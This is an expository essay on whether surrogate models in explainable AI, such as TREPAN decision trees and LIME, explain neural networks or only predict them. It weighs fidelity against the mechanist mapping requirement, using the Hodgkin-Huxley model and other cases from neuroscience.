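# Surrogate models and mechanistic explanation in explainable AI: when fitting inputs and outputs counts as explaining

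## Surrogate models, and the difference between predicting a system and explaining it

Explainable AI is research that tries to make opaque AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. One of its standard tools is the surrogate model, a simple model that researchers fit to the outputs of a complicated one. For example, a short decision tree might sort loan applications in nearly the same way as a large neural network. Some philosophers of science and AI researchers hold that such a tree explains the network. Others hold that it only predicts what the network will do, and that the tree's rules describe only the tree.

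### Why a trained network is opaque

The target system in these debates is the trained AI model whose behaviour someone wants to explain, usually a deep neural network. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and, if the sum passes a threshold, sends a signal to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets an example wrong, so programmers don't write the rule that the finished network uses to tell a cat from a dog.

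The developers can inspect all of this. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that they know how the units work and connect and which algorithm set the weights, but in a sense still do not know why the network does what it does. Some networks have hundreds of billions of connections, and it is often unclear what any one unit contributes. Sullivan, a philosopher whom Fleisher cites, uses the term "link uncertainty" for this lack of knowledge about which components of the network correspond to which features of the world. Fleisher adds that learning these correspondences would not entirely remove the opacity, because the features are likely to be complex and to look arbitrary to humans. Networks are also opaque because companies keep code secret and most people cannot read code, but publishing the code and teaching people to read it would not remove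 this deeper kind of opacity.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez takes a more exact definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations. Under this definition, a process is opaque when nobody can break the path from inputs to outputs into modular steps that are acceptable both individually and together.

A network can be opaque in this sense and still be perfectly predictable. Anyone who has the weights can run it on any input and get its exact output. If people wanted only predictions, they would have little reason to build a surrogate except to save computing power.

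### Global surrogates and fidelity

Let $f$ be the target system and $g$ the surrogate. Fidelity is how closely the outputs of $g$ match those of $f$ on a stated set of inputs $X$. For a system that sorts inputs into classes, the simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(g, f) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[g(x) = f(x)]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. When the outputs are probabilities, researchers measure the size of the error instead. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, uses the root mean squared error over 50,000 synthetic inputs near the case in question, so a lower figure means higher fidelity.

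A global surrogate has to match $f$ over all inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, gives an early example. Its algorithm, TREPAN, turns a neural network into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a class label. TREPAN labels each training example with the network's output, even when that output is wrong. It can also generate new examples and label them in the same way. This is useful in the lower branches of the tree, where an ordinary algorithm has few examples left to learn from. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples before it chooses each test.

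Fidelity therefore differs from accuracy, which measures agreement with the truth. On a heart-disease data set, Craven and Shavlik's networks classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly and the extracted trees 81.8%, while tree and network agreed on 94.1%. On a set of DNA promoters, the trees classified 87.6% of cases correctly but agreed with the networks on only 85.7%. A surrogate can thus predict the truth better than it predicts the outputs of the system it stands in for. For studying the system, it is better to train the surrogate on the system's outputs, which *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) notes can raise fidelity substantially.

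*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) presents a more recent method for building trees. The algorithm estimates the distribution of the training inputs and starts with a single-leaf tree. To split a leaf, it draws new inputs from this distribution that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, runs $f$ on them, and picks the new test that best separates the labels. It repeats this until the tree reaches the chosen size. For a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, the trees reached a fidelity of 0.956, measured by F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

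Bastani and his co-authors conclude from figures like this one that, as long as the tree is a good approximation, "it mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". Their formula for fidelity, however, compares only outputs. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this kind of agreement external fidelity and warns that it does not guarantee that the surrogate reaches its decisions the same way as the original. In the 2017 experiments, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees for a diabetes-risk benchmark, using 20,000 samples for each split, and on average only 67% of the corresponding nodes in two trees contained the same test. The rival method reached only 25%, but where two trees differ, at most one of them can mirror the original model's computation.

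Researchers also need to state which inputs they used to measure fidelity, since a high average may hide poor agreement on some of them. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared the fidelity of global surrogates across subgroups of people and found gaps of 0 to 13.5%. Gaps remained even when the black box was trained on equal numbers of examples from each subgroup.

### LIME: a surrogate for one decision

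A local surrogate has to match $f$ only near one input. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) motivates this by noting that a straight line may approximate the whole boundary between two classes very poorly and still fit a small stretch of it very well. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the target system's outputs.

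Suppose that a classifier has labelled a newsgroup message as being about atheism, and a user wants to know why. LIME goes through these steps:

1. It rewrites the message $x$ as a list of ones and zeros, $x'$, in which each entry records whether a given word is present. The classifier may use a much less readable representation internally.
2. It perturbs the message by deleting words at random, which gives a set of shortened lists $z'$ and the corresponding texts $z$.
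3. It runs the classifier on each text and records the output $f(z)$, here the probability of the label "atheism".
4. It gives each text a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Texts close to the original count for most.
5. It fits a sparse linear model $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$ to these weighted results. "Sparse" means that only a few words may have a weight other than zero, and those words and weights are the explanation that the user sees.

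Ribeiro and his co-authors state the goal of the fitting as a single objective:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $G$ is the class of candidate models. The loss $L$ is the weighted squared error, so it grows when $g$ differs from $f$ near $x$. The penalty $\Omega$ measures complexity. For linear models of text, it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact optimum is impractical, so LIME first selects $K$ words with Lasso, a standard technique for choosing a few useful variables out of many, and then computes their weights by least squares.

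The newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, yet the words behind its prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A user who saw only the accuracy figure might well have trusted the classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge three limits of LIME. If $f$ is highly non-linear even close to $x$, no linear model will be faithful to it there, although LIME can estimate how well its own model fits the samples. The chosen vocabulary may also be too limited. For example, a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the whole picture, which a list of image patches cannot show. A faithful local model also may not hold elsewhere, because a feature that matters near one input may be irrelevant near another.

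### Explanation, mechanism and understanding

Whether any of this counts as explaining depends in part on what someone is trying to explain. Philosophers call that fact or capacity the explanandum. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) pairs it with the explanans, which is what explains it. If the explanandum is that a window shattered, the explanans might be that somebody threw a rock at it.

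A phenomenological model describes or predicts what a system does without saying which parts and activities produce it. Balmer's formula, for instance, gives the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, and a student can use it without knowing why hydrogen emits those wavelengths. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls these "phenomenal models" and says they do not explain. He contrasts them with mechanistic explanations, which describe how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce its behaviour.

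*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) uses a rainbow to contrast two styles of explanation. One can deduce the rainbow from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, or one can follow the sun's rays as they enter the raindrops and bend. Mechanists want the second kind of explanation. Functionalists, among others, reply that a mathematical model may explain a phenomenon without any claim about the underlying causal mechanism. The definitions above do not settle this dispute, so for now, calling a surrogate "phenomenological" only describes its content.

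Understanding is a state of a person, while an explanation is a body of information. On the account Fleisher adopts, a person understands why something is so if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the causal information it contains. Understanding comes in degrees, and most philosophers who write about it accept that a person can still understand something when the explanation contains some falsehood. Fleisher uses this point to defend LIME. So a user study in which people learn to work with a surrogate is evidence about understanding, but it cannot by itself show that the surrogate describes the target's parts correctly.

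### Marr's three levels

Many of these authors use vocabulary from *The Philosophy and the Approach*, in which the vision scientist Marr argued that one must understand an information-processing device at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits how we think bills should work: buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the total. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the device does it. A register may use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9, but it could also work in binary. The level of hardware concerns the physical parts. The register has wires and transistors, but a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm.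 Marr stressed that the levels constrain each other only loosely, so many algorithms can perform the same computation and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm.

Páez places surrogate models entirely at Marr's computational level because they contain no information about the target's algorithm or hardware. They may not fully qualify even for that level, which covers why a system computes a function as well as what function it computes. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators have kept the "what" and dropped the "why". In their example, a network of neurons converts signals about the velocity of the eyes into signals about their position. The network performs mathematical integration because a change of position is the integral of velocity over time, so this operation will move the eyes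 to the right place. A decision tree fitted to the outputs of a loan classifier approximates the function that the classifier computes but doesn't show why that function suits the task. The tree is still useful when nobody could previously state the function in a readable form.

### A worked example: two out of three

A small circuit makes the difference between the levels easy to check. It has three inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and outputs 1 when at least two of them are on. Each pair of inputs feeds an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are on. The three AND gates feed an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1.

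One model of this circuit adds the three inputs and tests whether the total is at least 2. Another is a lookup table that lists the eight possible inputs with their outputs. A simple fitting procedure would produce the adding model. An ordinary least-squares fit to the eight cases gives each input a weight of ½ and adds a constant of −¼, and testing whether the result is above ½ is equivalent to testing whether the total is at least 2. TREPAN could also produce the adding model, because Craven and Shavlik allow tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions", which are logically equivalent to three ANDs joined by an OR.

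| Inputs 1, 2, 3 | Total | AND gates that are on | Output of circuit, adding model and table | Circuit with the gate for inputs 1 and 2 forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
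| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | all three | 1 | 1 |

Both models have a fidelity of 1, the maximum, over every possible input, so collecting more data would not help to choose between them. But suppose an engineer forces the AND gate for inputs 1 and 2 to output 0 whatever it receives. The circuit's output for (1,1,0) falls from 1 to 0, because no other gate is on. Its output for (1,1,1) stays at 1, because the other two gates are still on.

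Neither model predicts this, because neither has a gate to force. The closest match in the adding model is the running total after inputs 1 and 2. If we force that total to 0, the final total can never exceed 1, so the model outputs 0 for every input, including (1,1,1), where the damaged circuit outputs 1. The match fails because the circuit has no running total. We can repair the adding model afterwards by counting input 3 double and setting the threshold to 3, which makes it match the damaged circuit on all eight inputs. But we have to observe the damaged circuit to find those numbers, since nothing in the original model points to them.

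The adding model can still be a good surrogate, because its fidelity is judged only on what the intact circuit outputs for a given input, and it always predicts that correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a surrogate as a simpler description that answers a chosen set of causal queries about a target, and measures fidelity by the error on those queries. If the set includes what happens when a gate fails, the adding model and the table no longer qualify, and a surrogate would have to represent the gates. Some researchers use the word in this wider sense. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026), for example, applies it to mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to explain neural networks by finding the internal parts and computations that produce their behaviour. Unless otherwise stated, "surrogate" here has the narrower meaning of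 a model fitted to outputs.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask for an explanation of an AI system may want to know why it gave a particular output, what it does in general, or how it does it. Räz correspondingly distinguishes a single output, the input-output function $F$ that the system has learned, and the model $M$ that computes $F$. Páez makes part of the same distinction when he says that local methods explain decisions and global methods explain capabilities.

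The circuit output 1 for (1,1,0) because inputs 1 and 2 were on, and switching off either would have given 0. In general, it outputs 1 whenever at least two inputs are on. It does this with three AND gates and an OR gate. The adding model gives the correct reason for the output and the correct general rule, but it would give the wrong mechanism, since the circuit does not add.

Much of the trouble comes from treating evidence about what a system does as evidence about how it does it. A fidelity score measures only how closely a surrogate tree's outputs match the system's, so a high score doesn't show that the tree mirrors the system's computation. Readers can easily make a similar mistake with a LIME report, taking its list of the words a prediction depended on for a record of the steps the classifier took to reach its output.

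The questions also overlap. Räz observes that people affected by a decision may need an explanation that draws on a system's inner workings even if they have no interest in those workings. For example, someone who asks why the damaged circuit now outputs 0 for (1,1,0) is asking about a single output, but the answer is that a gate has failed. A rejected loan applicant is often in a different position. If she wants to know which small change to her application would have led to approval, a local surrogate that is faithful around her case may be all she needs.

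## The mechanist view: a model explains only if its parts correspond to parts of the system

Mechanists are philosophers of science who hold that explaining what a system does requires describing the parts, activities and organisation that produce its behaviour. Most of them study biology and neuroscience, where many models match the data without describing any mechanism. Craver gives the example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which reproduce the human ability to multiply numbers. Most people do not multiply by adding lengths, so studying the sticks would not show how people do it. A mechanist can make the same objection to a surrogate that reproduces a network's outputs.

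### Data summaries, conjectures and mechanisms

Craver starts from a weak standard he calls phenomenal adequacy, which a model meets when its mapping from inputs to outputs is similar enough to the system's for the modeller's purposes. Fidelity measures much the same thing in surrogates. A model can do very well by this standard and explain nothing. A model of a rooster's body clock predicts the sunrise, and Ptolemy's epicycles predict where the planets will appear, but neither explains why the sun rises or the planets move.

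A phenomenological model leaves the inside of the system as a black box. A how-possibly model includes conjectured parts that could produce the behaviour, without evidence that the system has them. For example, a programmer can simulate part of human vision in LISP without believing that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. A how-actually model describes the components, activities and organisation that actually produce the behaviour. Craver accepts only how-actually models as adequate explanations.

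He also ranks models by how complete they are. A mechanism sketch describes some of the mechanism and leaves gaps, which modellers often cover with words such as "encode", "process" or "represent". These words are harmless as placeholders for future work, but people who forget that "encode" stands for an unknown process have only the illusion of understanding it.

Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, points out that a model's completeness is separate from the evidence for it. Better evidence can turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually model without any change to its content. A surrogate such as a decision tree fitted to a network is a phenomenological model if its maker offers it as a summary of the network's outputs. If the maker offers it as an account of the steps the network goes through, the same tree becomes a how-possibly model and needs evidence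 about those steps.

Craver defends his distinctions on practical grounds. People who know the mechanism can predict what will happen when conditions change, so they have more control over the system. He cites experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Povinelli gave chimpanzees a stick and a clear tube with a peanut inside, next to a small trap in the tube's floor. Only three of the seven chimpanzees learned to push from the side furthest from the peanut. They kept following this rule even when Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap on top and made it harmless. They had apparently learned a regularity without learning why it held. Craver calls this evidence indirect, and it does not show that only a mechanism can explain. But it does show that someone can follow a rule that has fit every case so far and still be unable to tell when it no longer matters.

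### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turn this view into a test for mathematical models. They call it the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, and Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes it in full. In a successful explanatory model:

- the variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon;
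- the dependencies that the model posits among these variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

The condition on dependencies matters because a model can include the right parts but connect them wrongly. A diagram of the two-out-of-three circuit that showed all the gates but connected them in the wrong order would satisfy only the condition on variables.

Kaplan and Craver were answering philosophers such as Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero, who had argued that a model explains if it describes the observed phenomena accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Kaplan and Craver examine, among other models, the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which describes how people coordinate movements of their two hands. Its main variable is how far the hands are out of step. That is part of the behaviour to be explained, so on the mechanist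 view the model redescribes the behaviour compactly without representing anything that produces it.

Mechanists argue that prediction needs only a reliable correlation, which can hold for many reasons. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both. People can also infer a cause from its effect, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. Explanation requires factors causally relevant to what is being explained, so predictive success alone cannot show that a model explains.

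How much of a model must correspond to the mechanism is less clear. Kaplan and Craver allow idealisations and omissions, and Ross quotes Kaplan as requiring only that at least one variable and one dependency correspond to something in the mechanism. Taken literally, this would allow a model with one real part and twenty invented ones to count as an explanation. It seems better to apply the requirement to each part, so that a model explains only through the parts that correspond to something in the mechanism. This fits Kaplan and Craver's statement that models explain only to the extent that they reveal a mechanism's causal structure.

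### Hodgkin and Huxley's curve and its particles

The case at the centre of this debate is a model of the action potential, the brief electrical spike with which a neuron sends a signal. At rest, the inside of a typical neuron is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a spike, sodium ions rush in and the voltage climbs to about +35 millivolts, then potassium ions flow out and it falls again. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked this out in experiments on the giant axon of the squid, and in 1952 they published an equation for the total current across the membrane:

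$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + \bar g_K\, n^4 (V - V_K) + \bar g_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{Na}) + \bar g_l (V - V_l)$$

The term with $C_M$, the membrane's capacity to store charge, is the current that charges the membrane. The other terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. Each of these currents is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions can cross, multiplied by the electrical force that drives them. The constants $\bar g_K$ and $\bar g_{Na}$ are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ range from 0 to 1 and change with voltage and time, so $n^4$ is the fraction of the maximum potassium conductance at a given moment.

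According to Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley’s Achievement?*, Hodgkin and Huxley measured the maximum conductances directly but chose the expressions in $n$, $m$ and $h$ to fit their curves. Raising $n$ to the fourth power helps with the fit by making a curve that would rise immediately start slowly. Suppose that after a change of voltage $n$ rises as $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, with time constant $\tau$. At $t = 0.5\tau$, $n$ has reached 0.39 but $n^4$ is only 0.02. At $t = 3\tau$, $n$ is 0.95 and $n^4$ is 0.82. One can choose the exponent for this effect without assuming anything about molecules.

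But the exponents also suggested a mechanism. If potassium can cross the membrane only where four similar particles are in position, and each is independently in position with probability $n$, then the chance that all four are is $n^4$. For sodium, $m^3h$ would be the chance that three activating molecules are in position and no inactivating molecule is in the way.

Hodgkin and Huxley mentioned this picture but declined to rely on it. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, since equations of very different form would probably have fitted equally well. Craver adds that they could have described the sodium current with one variable and used two because the curves were easier to fit that way. He compares their model to Ptolemy's. Levy, however, quotes their next sentence, which claims that changes in permeability of the kind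 they had measured are "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of the phenomena. They therefore claimed to have explained the spike by changes in permeability, but not how the membrane makes those changes.

The idea of a channel remained doubtful for a long time. Bertil Hille, one of the researchers who took up the question, recalled that between 1965 and 1973 senior scientists at meetings of the Biophysical Society would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Craver and Levy between them report how the guesses of 1952 turned out:

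| The picture in 1952 | What later research found |
|---|---|
| Potassium crosses when four similar particles are in position | The potassium channel has four subunits, which change shape as it opens |
| The particles move from one side of the membrane to the other | Opening involves no such crossing: the channel is a water-filled pore that twists open |
| An inactivating molecule can stop the flow of sodium | A ball of protein on a chain inactivates the sodium channel |
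| The gating particles carry an electric charge | A sodium channel moves a small charge as it opens, and Hodgkin and Huxley's estimate of the particles' charge was accurate |

Craver calls the match between the equations and the channels imperfect and "merely fortuitous". That seems too dismissive of the charge estimate, which Hodgkin and Huxley obtained from a physical assumption about particles with two states. But he is right about the exponent, because the potassium curve gave Hodgkin and Huxley no good reason to prefer four subunits to another arrangement that would produce the same curve. Researchers had to look for the subunits by other means, and they might have found a different number or none.

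From this history Craver draws five conditions for telling real components from fictional posits:

1. A real part has a stable cluster of properties. Biochemists could sequence the channels, describe their shape and sort them into subtypes.
2. Independent methods detect it. Researchers have recorded the current through single channels, altered channels by mutation and examined them with X-rays.
3. One can use it to change other things, as when manipulating sodium channels changes the voltage.
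4. It exists under the conditions that the explanation is about, and not only in a contrived experiment.
5. It is relevant to the phenomenon. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, prevents the action potential.

Craver admits that there is no clear threshold at which a posit becomes an established part. But researchers can use the conditions to decide what to look for, and none of the conditions depends on how well the original curve fitted.

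### What a surrogate's coefficients and nodes commit its user to

Applied to AI, the case gives an argument about ontic commitment, the claim that the parts a model names exist in the target system:

1. Anyone who offers a surrogate as a mechanistic explanation of a network thereby claims that the network contains the parts and dependencies that the surrogate names.
2. The usual evidence for a surrogate is its fidelity, which compares outputs.
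3. Models with different parts can have the same outputs.
4. Fidelity alone therefore does not justify the claim, and whoever makes it needs separate evidence about the network's interior.

The argument doesn't show that the parts are absent. If the target system is a linear model, a linear surrogate may recover its coefficients. The argument also doesn't apply to people who use the surrogate only to predict, because they make no claim about the network's parts.

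LIME may give the word "Posting" a large positive weight when it explains a classifier's prediction that a message is about atheism. The weight estimates how much the word's presence changes the classifier's output for similar messages. If the classifier is a neural network, it need not store that number. The word's influence may run through thousands of connections, and the weight could change if LIME sampled a different neighbourhood around the message. A user can take more samples to check whether the weight accurately summarises the output's sensitivity to the word, but LIME does not test whether the weight is the strength of a connection inside the network.

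A node in a surrogate decision tree need not correspond to any part of the network, even though the tree looks like a procedure the network might follow. Suppose that the top node of a surrogate for a loan classifier tests whether the applicant's income is above 30,000, and the node below it tests existing debt. The network may combine income and debt from the first layer onwards and never compare income with anything. The threshold and the order of the tests come from the fitting algorithm, which chose the best split it found at each node and put the most useful one first.

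Researchers could test such a node against Craver's conditions, much as biologists tested the gating particles. They could look for a pattern of activity that changes sharply when income passes 30,000, across many different applicants. They could then check whether several methods find the same pattern, whether it occurs with ordinary applications, and whether changing it alters the decision as the tree implies. If the pattern passes these tests, the node becomes a supported claim about the network, even though the surrogate's fidelity hasn't changed.

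### Two ideas of what an explanation is

The dispute partly depends on what people expect an explanation to achieve. In *Model and World*, Povich (2017) traces the distinction between epistemic and ontic conceptions of explanation to the philosopher Wesley Salmon. On an epistemic conception, an explanation shows why one should have expected the phenomenon. In the classic version, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948) described an explanation as an argument that derives a description of the phenomenon from at least one law of nature and some particular conditions. On an ontic conception, an explanation fits the phenomenon into relations that exist in the world, such as those between causes and effects or between a mechanism and its parts.

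Philosophers turned to causes because a sound derivation can fail to explain. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and the height does explain the shadow. One can also derive the height from the shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The derivations are equally good as arguments, but only the first runs from cause to effect.

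A high-fidelity surrogate does well on a loose version of the epistemic conception. Given its rule and an applicant's details, one can derive the network's probable decision, so the decision is no longer surprising. Hempel and Oppenheim would still ask for a law, and a fitted rule is hardly a law. The ontic conception requires the rule to track something the decision depends on. Suppose a network uses income but ignores postcodes, and poor applicants in the available data live in a few districts. A global surrogate might split on postcode and predict well. It would resemble the barometer, because moving an applicant to another district would change the surrogate's output but not the network's.

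Mechanists can accept that explanations are things people write down and read. Salmon allowed that an explanation could be either the structure in the world or a description of it. Craver accepts that the context of a question determines how much detail a good answer needs. He insists only that whether a given detail is relevant is an objective fact about the system.

### Does the view demand too much detail?

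Levy thinks Craver is wrong to treat Hodgkin and Huxley's model as a sketch. A sketch omits something the modeller doesn't know, so filling the gap improves the explanation, whereas an abstraction omits something because it is irrelevant to the question. On Levy's reading, the model answers the question of how events in a great many molecules add up to a spike in a whole cell. For that purpose, it is enough to treat the membrane as full of separate gates, each switching at random between open and closed, independently of the others, with a probability that depends on the voltage.

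With many gates, the randomness nearly disappears. If each gate is open with probability $p$, the typical fluctuation in the number of open gates, relative to its average, is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$ for $N$ gates. With $p = 0.5$ this is 10% for 100 gates and 1% for 10,000, so a whole cell can follow a smooth equation even though its individual gates do not. Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture, because temperature changed how fast the conductance rose but not its maximum. One would expect this if warmth made the gates switch faster without changing their number. Stronger confirmation, which did not require knowing the channel's structure, came from recordings of single sodium channels that Sigworth and Neher published in 1980. The current through one channel jumped between levels at random, and the sum of several hundred such recordings resembled the current of a whole cell.

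Levy's objection succeeds against the idea that more molecular detail always makes a better explanation, but it does much less to undermine the mapping requirement. His account needs membranes to contain separate gates that open and close, and he cites the single-channel recordings because they show that such gates exist. He even calls the large-scale part of the model a mechanistic explanation, since it breaks the total current down into distinct ionic currents. Hodgkin and Huxley had manipulated the sodium and potassium currents separately, so the model's terms for them had support beyond the fit of the final curve. A surrogate trained only on outputs has no comparable support. Because the fitting procedure never had any information about the network's parts, the surrogate's maker has not identified irrelevant parts and left them out.

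### Models that explain without mapping

Ross presents a model that she thinks is explanatory even though its variables don't map onto any component. The neurons that Hodgkin called class I begin firing very slowly when they receive a weak current and speed up smoothly as the current grows. They occur in animals as different as rats and crustaceans, and their molecular make-up varies widely. There are more than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of ion channel. Neuroscientists wanted to know why such different cells behave alike.

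In 1986 Ermentrout and Kopell supplied the central part of an answer. They studied a family of models that all pass from rest to firing through the same kind of mathematical transition, and proved that every one of them transforms into a single equation:

$$\theta' = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\,r$$

Here $\theta$ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, which the model represents as a point on a circle, and $r$ represents the input. When $r$ is negative, the neuron settles at rest. When $r$ is positive, $\theta$ keeps going around the circle, and each full turn is one spike. Substituting $x = \tan(\theta/2)$ reduces the equation to $x' = x^2 + r$, so a full turn takes $\pi/\sqrt{r}$ units of the model's time and the firing rate is $\sqrt{r}/\pi$. This rate rises continuously from zero, as it does in class I neurons.

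Neither $\theta$ nor $r$ stands for a part of a neuron, so the equation does not meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement, and on Craver's account it would be a black box. Ross replies that the explanation includes both the equation and the techniques used to derive it, which show why this behaviour does not depend on the molecular differences. She agrees that a mechanism may explain why one particular neuron fires as it does. But describing that neuron's channels would not explain what it has in common with a cell that has different channels.

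This is a good reason to doubt that every explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic, but it does little to defend ordinary surrogates. Ermentrout and Kopell derived their equation from other models of neurons and proved which features survive the simplification. Someone who fits a tree to a network's outputs has no such proof. If ten networks with different weights all agree closely with the same tree, the tree describes what their behaviour has in common. To explain why they all behave this way, one would still have to show which of their differences don't matter and why.

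Weiskopf's objection comes closer to the case of surrogates, because the models he defends have parts that researchers may never find in the brain. One of them, ALCOVE, classifies an object by comparing it with remembered examples, and has "attentional gates" that set how much colour, shape and other features count. Another, JIM, recognises objects from their simple three-dimensional parts. It has special links that make separate cells fire in step and carry signals at infinite speed, which its designers admit is incorrect. Weiskopf argues that such models can explain by capturing a system's functional organisation, even when the functional divisions cut across the anatomical ones. The brain needs no gate at any particular place, as long as attention has the effect the model assigns to the gate.

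Weiskopf also argues that attention meets Craver's own conditions for a real part. It has stable effects on how people classify objects, which things they judge to be similar and what errors they make. Experimenters can shift it with rewards and disrupt it with distractions. This is independent evidence about people, and a mechanist has good reason to accept it. But Weiskopf also cites researchers' ability to run ALCOVE as a program, change its settings and damage it artificially. Those experiments show how ALCOVE behaves, which is evidence about people only if ALCOVE already has the right causal structure. Similarly, pruning a branch from a surrogate tree can change the tree's answers without affecting the network.

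Defending the mechanists, Povich replies that Weiskopf's models are mechanism sketches, and he cites research that combines such models with brain imaging. He counts any set of structural properties that researchers can robustly detect as a part, even if it lacks neat boundaries or a single location. Weiskopf warns that if spread-out processes count as parts, it becomes hard to tell where a mechanism ends. This question matters in practice for neural networks because the parts that interpretability researchers propose, such as the features that sparse autoencoders extract, are often patterns spread over many units.

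### Realism, and a looser requirement

The requirement that a model's parts correspond to parts of the system appears to presuppose scientific realism, the view that successful science gives us true beliefs about things we cannot observe. Bas van Fraassen rejects realism and holds that accepting a theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things. Someone who agrees with him might accept every prediction of channel theory and see no reason why channels must exist for the theory to explain anything.

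Craver's practical argument does not answer this completely, because an opponent of realism can agree that models that include channels give better control and still suspend judgement about whether channels exist. But the mechanist need not be a realist about everything. Hodgkin and Huxley believed in the ionic currents and treated the gating particles as a convenience, which was sensible given what they had measured. The dispute over realism matters even less with AI systems. A developer can inspect every weight and record every activation, so nobody doubts that the units exist. The disagreement is over larger parts, such as a group of units that supposedly compares income with a threshold, and people can settle much of it by experiment without first agreeing about realism.

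Povich tries to meet other objections by loosening the mapping requirement. On his generalized ontic conception, a model explains if and only if it gives approximately true information about the structures on which the explanandum depends. These structures include causes and mechanisms but may also include things that are neither. Povich argues that this makes room for minimal models, the class to which Ross assigns her example. Giving information is also a weaker requirement than mapping, because one can convey something about a mechanism by stating what it is not like, without representing any of its parts. A purely phenomenological model still fails to explain, because it gives information only about the explanandum and not about what the explanandum depends on.

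Surrogates fare better under this version. If deleting "Posting" reliably lowers a classifier's score for atheism, then some route inside the classifier leads from that word to the output, which rules out any account on which the classifier ignores the word. This gives us a little information about the mechanism but doesn't identify any of its parts. Povich acknowledges a drawback of the looser standard. How much information a model carries depends on what its reader already knows, so the same model might explain for one person and not for another. He proposes measuring the information against all scientific background knowledge instead. Even then, we would learn more from a surrogate about the causes of an output than about the parts responsible for a capacity.

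### Mechanists on AI

In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) apply the mechanist view to AI research. They argue that much of explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy that fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that people need this functional understanding to meet demands such as safety. They recommend that AI researchers coordinate several strategies of discovery, as life scientists do, to uncover a system's functional organisation. The history of the ion channel supports this advice, since researchers learned from electrical recordings that channels switch between open and closed, but needed structural studies to learn how.

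In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza describes how researchers decompose a network into candidate parts, which may be neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activation. They then work out what each part does and show how the parts together produce the behaviour. A surrogate tree could help at the start by suggesting distinctions to look for, such as the income threshold in the loan example, but it could not replace the search inside the network.

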